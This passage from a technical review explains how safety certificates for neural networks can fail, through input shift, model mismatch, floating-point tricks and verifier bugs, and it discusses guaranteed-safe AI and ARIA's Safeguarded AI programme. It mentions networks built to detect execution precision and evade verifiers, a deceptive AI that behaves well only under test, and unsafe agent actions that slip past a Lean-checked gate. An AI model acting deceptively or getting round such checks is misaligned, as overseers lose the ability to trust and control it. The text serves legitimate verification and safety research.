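A tester can also fit the specification to the results. After seeing three failures, all on prompts of more than 500 words, a tester might decide to certify the system for shorter prompts only. The usual sign is an oddly specific condition that matches the observed failures, and testing on a new sample shows whether the specification holds up. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* requires the event to be fixed independently of the samples, or a bound that covers all the candidates together. With such a bound, a tester who wants to choose freely among 20 specifications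 after the test needs ln(20/δ)/ε samples, which for ε = 10⁻³ is only about twice as many (5,992 instead of 2,996). SAVER's scenario method also lets the tester choose the size of the safe set from the data, because its sample-size rule accounts for that choice.

Reporting the most striking of several results has the same effect. The Lumos driving tests produced 12 intervals, each with 95% confidence, so the chance that all 12 are correct could be as low as 40%. Dividing the 5% chance of error among the 12 intervals raises the upper limit for Qwen2-VL's right turns in the rain from 0.10 to about 0.12, which is too small a change to alter that finding.

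## Judging a certificate

Even if a tester draws independent samples and fixes the stopping rule in advance, the resulting certificate may not hold in real use if the inputs there come from a different distribution. Bounds from sound intervals and machine-checked proofs also depend on assumptions about the inputs, the arithmetic and the software, and may be false if any of those assumptions is false.

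### When the input distribution is wrong

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If a system fails with probability at most ε under the assumed distribution, and the real distribution is within total variation distance δ of it, then

P(failure in real use) ≤ ε + δ.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, the guarantee is only 1.0001%. Improving ε to 10⁻⁹ would make almost no difference.

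The network in the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2), fails when x exceeds 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for a standard normal x. Suppose a faulty sensor reports x = 6 in 1% of cases and the other readings are standard normal. The total variation distance between this input distribution and the standard normal is exactly 0.01, and the network fails on about 1% of inputs.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the distance is about 0.046, so the bound is 4.6%, but the network fails with probability 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The bound is so much higher because it covers the case where all the displaced probability lands on failures, whereas a slightly wider bell curve puts most of it on safe inputs.

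Data alone cannot give an upper limit on δ for continuous inputs. Suppose 10¹⁵ points are drawn from the assumed distribution, and every input in use is then picked at random from those points. The distance between the two distributions is 1, yet a million inputs from one would look just like a million from the other. An upper limit therefore has to come from knowledge of how the inputs arise. Monitoring can still show that δ is large, because any event that is much more common in use than under the assumed distribution gives a lower limit.

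### Certificates for a set of distributions

A distribution-robust certificate bounds the failure probability for every distribution in a set, as Berrada and colleagues proposed. How much it can promise depends on how the set is defined. For the running network:

| Permitted distributions of x | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Standard normal only | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation at most 1.1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
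| Density at most 10 times the standard normal's | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Within 2-Wasserstein distance 0.1 of the standard normal | 0.27% |
| Within total variation distance 0.01 of the standard normal | 1.0% |
| Any distribution | 100% |

In the Wasserstein case, the worst distribution is the standard normal with its highest 0.27% of readings, those above about 2.8, moved just past 5. The second and third sets keep the failure probability small, but they leave out the faulty sensor. The third even leaves out the normal distribution with standard deviation 1.1, whose density is more than ten times the standard normal's beyond x = 5.26.

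A certificate for a whole set cannot guarantee a small failure probability if the set is wide enough to include faults. The size of the set also remains an assumption. It is often better to certify a small ε for a narrow set and measure the rate of faulty inputs separately. If 2,995 independent inputs contain no fault, the fault rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, and this 0.1% then makes up most of the total failure bound because ε is much smaller.

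### Model errors away from the data

A certificate for a controller also assumes a model of how the controlled system moves. In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study whether a fixed sequence of commands planned in a simulator can be certified before a real robot carries it out, given a few recorded movements of that robot.

If the plan passes through a state that the robot has never visited, the recorded data can't support a guarantee of any finite width there. Start with any model error that fits the data, and consider a smooth bump that has height a at the unvisited state and is zero at the recorded points. Adding the bump to the error gives one possible robot, and subtracting it gives another. Both fit the data, but their next states differ by 2a, so any region that contains both must be at least 2a wide, and the data put no limit on a.

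To get a finite guarantee, the user has to assume a limit on how fast the model error changes from one state to another. Recordings can disprove this limit but cannot prove it. If the error is exactly 0.1 at one state and 0.5 at a state one unit away, a limit of 0.3 per unit is false, while a limit of 0.5 fits these two states but may be false elsewhere. In tests on two benchmark systems, Huang and colleagues found that methods calibrated on the recorded data could keep predicting a narrow region after the true path had left it.

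### Real arithmetic and floating-point execution

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In double precision, or with the operations in a different order, it equals 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision or order of operations used to run them and change their behaviour accordingly. The real-valued version is harmless, so a verifier certifies it, but the deployed version can flip every classification. Every verifier they tested gave bounds that some deployed network violated.

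Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it then describes the real-valued network more accurately, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Parallel hardware may also add numbers in a different order on each run, so a verifier would have to cover every possible order. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), describes a search for inputs on which rounding breaks the guarantee of a complete verifier.

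Ordinary rounding, without a planted switch, does much less damage, and a probability bound can allow for it. If the deployed output is always within η of the real-valued output, then

P(deployed output < c) ≤ P(f(x) < c + η).

For the running network, η = 0.01 raises the bound from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁷. It is difficult to prove that η holds for every order of operations. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding errors have a known limit.

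The VNN-COMP competition faces this problem when it judges counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the input must now meet the specification exactly, and that one fixed program recomputes the output. If that output misses the required value by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the software.

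### False proofs from verifiers

A verifier is a large program and has bugs. These are hard to find, because when one tool reports a proof and no tool finds a counterexample, usually nobody knows the right answer. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a VNN-COMP benchmark of vision transformers, a result that later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test with known answers. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen points and to classify nearby inputs correctly. They kept only the points that strong automated attacks failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any proof that a network is robust around one of its hidden counterexamples is false.

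Three well-known verifiers produced such proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with an average-pooling layer. On one of these, with nine hidden counterexamples, each tool reported nine false proofs when it split on units. When they split on inputs, α,β-CROWN reported six and NeuralSAT three.
- The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs in 30 cases, on one network with tanh units and two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

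The first two tools failed together because both relied on a library called auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that the step between pooling windows always equals the window's width. Its developers have since fixed the bug, but agreement between two verifiers is still weak evidence if they share code. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs from PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, although neither supported the vision transformers.

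VNN-COMP has since adopted tests of this kind. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample, so any reported proof indicated a bug. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The counts ranged from one for α,β-CROWN, which won with 3,164 solved instances, to 955 for Agate, an early prototype. Ladner and colleagues count both kinds of error together, so these figures are not rates of false proofs. They also omit any false proof that no other tool refuted.

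In a probabilistic certificate, a false proof for one cell can leave that cell's entire probability out of the computed failure probability. If a bug makes a verifier accept [4, 8] as safe for the network in the running example, the result omits nearly all of the failure probability.

### Proofs that another program can check

A mature verifier is a complex library for several platforms, so proving it correct would be close to infeasible. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes the alternative, in which the verifier outputs its proof and a much simpler program checks it.

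Marabou's proofs use Farkas' lemma. It states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Finding the multipliers takes work, but checking them takes only arithmetic. A proof that f(x) ≥ −1 on [−5, 5] for the running network has three cases:

1. For −5 ≤ x ≤ 0, the output is 0, and a violation would require 0 < −1.
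2. For 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, the output is x, and a violation would require x < −1. Adding x ≥ 0 gives 0 < −1.
3. For 2 ≤ x ≤ 5, the output is 4 − x, and a violation would require x > 5. Adding x ≤ 5 gives 5 > 5.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole range and that each one ends in a contradiction. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found them.

The first checker for Marabou's proofs was a C++ program that had no proof of correctness and used floating-point numbers itself. A later one, written in the theorem prover Imandra, uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

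Verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees still lack such certificates. A checker would need the list of cells, a proof for each, and evidence that no two cells overlap. It would also need guaranteed bounds on each cell's probability, which for a normal distribution require formalised probability theory. Even for worst-case claims, VNN-COMP doesn't yet require tools to submit their proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

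A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but the theorem is still about the real-valued network in a particular file. Someone has to confirm that the deployed system uses the same weights and settings.

### Adding up the errors

An author can add certified failure probabilities even if the failures are related, so the sum over all sources of error is a bound for the whole system. Take a vehicle in which one network reads the scene and another chooses the steering:

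| Source of error | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| The first network misreads the scene | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The second steers wrongly although the reading is correct | 10⁻⁶ |
| The input is one that the verifier left undecided | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total variation distance between assumed and real inputs | 10⁻³ |
| Total | 1.211 × 10⁻³ |

More work on the steering network would be wasted here because eliminating its error would lower the total by less than 0.1%. If the total applies to each decision, the bound reaches 1 after 826 decisions and then guarantees nothing.

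The chances that the bounds themselves are wrong must be added separately. If one bound has 95% confidence and another has 99%, both are correct with at least 94% confidence, because the chances of error add up to at most 6%. An author may multiply failure probabilities only if the failures are independent. If two cameras each miss a pedestrian with probability 10⁻³, they both miss with probability 10⁻⁶ when their failures are independent, but with probability as high as 10⁻³ when fog blinds both.

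Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, calculates how large a disturbance in its input a pipeline can tolerate, given that each stage may enlarge it. Each stage has a margin, the largest change it tolerates, and a gain, the factor by which it can enlarge a change. Dividing a stage's margin by the product of all earlier gains gives the largest change in the original input that the stage can tolerate, and the smallest of these values is the pipeline's limit. For three stages with margins of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, where the first two have gains of 2 and 3, the values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the limit is 0.1.

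The chance that the certificate itself is false adds to the error bound it states. If one certificate in 1,000 from a given tool rests on an undiscovered bug, a stated bound of 10⁻⁹ doesn't justify assuming an error probability much below 10⁻³. Justifying a lower figure requires other evidence, such as tests of the deployed system.

### The dispute over advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and others, proposes certificates of this kind for advanced AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, within the world model, the system meets the specification, for example by bounding the probability of an unacceptable effect.

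The main attraction is that the people relying on the proof don't have to trust the AI system that wrote it. A deceptive system might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, but a small checker will reject a false proof whoever produced it.

Critics answer that neither the world nor harm can be modelled well enough. The result about unvisited states supports the first point, since it shows that data cannot rule out large model errors in states where there are no observations. A powerful planner makes this problem worse. Suppose the world model is wrong about one plan in a million, and wrongly rates those plans as excellent. A planner that searches ten million plans for the best one will find about ten of these and probably choose one. The model's average accuracy is then weak evidence that it is right about the plan the system carries out.

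Even a correct proof about a system's actions covers only the harms someone wrote down. Koomullil tested an AI agent in a file-system sandbox, where a gate checked in Lean allowed an action only if it met stated conditions. The gate blocked 67% of the unsafe actions injected into the test, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The rest got through because the conditions didn't cover them. This is one experiment in a single-author company preprint, but it clearly shows a specification that was too narrow. Koomullil doesn't attempt to certify that an output is correct about the real world, since that would require formalising the world.

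Supporters can reply that a useful guarantee needs neither a complete model nor a full definition of harm. An electricity grid, for example, has well-understood physics, and keeping its frequency within limits is easy to specify. The model can include many possible behaviours instead of one prediction, and a monitor can compare it with incoming observations and hand control to a simple backup if they disagree. These replies work well for systems with a limited task and a safe state to fall back on, but are much less convincing for a general-purpose system that deals with people and other AI systems. For such a system, a model that includes enough behaviours to be trusted may give no useful bound, and a monitor may detect the mismatch only after the harm is done.

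The largest test of the idea so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that rapid AI progress had made building better tools more worthwhile than building specialised AI systems to use them.

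Nora Ammann, the new programme director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, that the programme cancelled its machine-learning branch and moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier US programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

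The change moves the work towards software, whose behaviour is far easier to model than the open world. It doesn't refute the original proposal, because neither reason for it is a technical failure. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which is where the critics expected the difficulty. The thesis includes plans for better ways for people to write and audit specifications, and for fair procedures for choosing acceptable risks. It reports no completed guarantee for a frontier AI system acting in the open world. On present evidence, the proposal is credible for bounded engineering tasks but unproven for general-purpose AI.

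### Questions to put to a certificate

1. Which system, input distribution, acceptable behaviour and failure probability does the claim name, and does it cover one use or a whole period of operation?
2. Is the result a sound bound, a statistical certificate or only an estimate?
3. How far can the real inputs or dynamics differ from the assumed ones before the bound fails, and what evidence supports that limit?
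4. Does the bound count every undecided or excluded input as a possible failure?
5. Do the number format, hardware, software and settings match those in use?
6. Has a program that shares no code with the verifier checked the proof?
7. Which error terms did the author add, and where did the calculation assume independence?
8. What harmful behaviour would still satisfy the specification, and who has looked for it?
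9. Which changes, such as retraining or a new sensor, make the certificate void?
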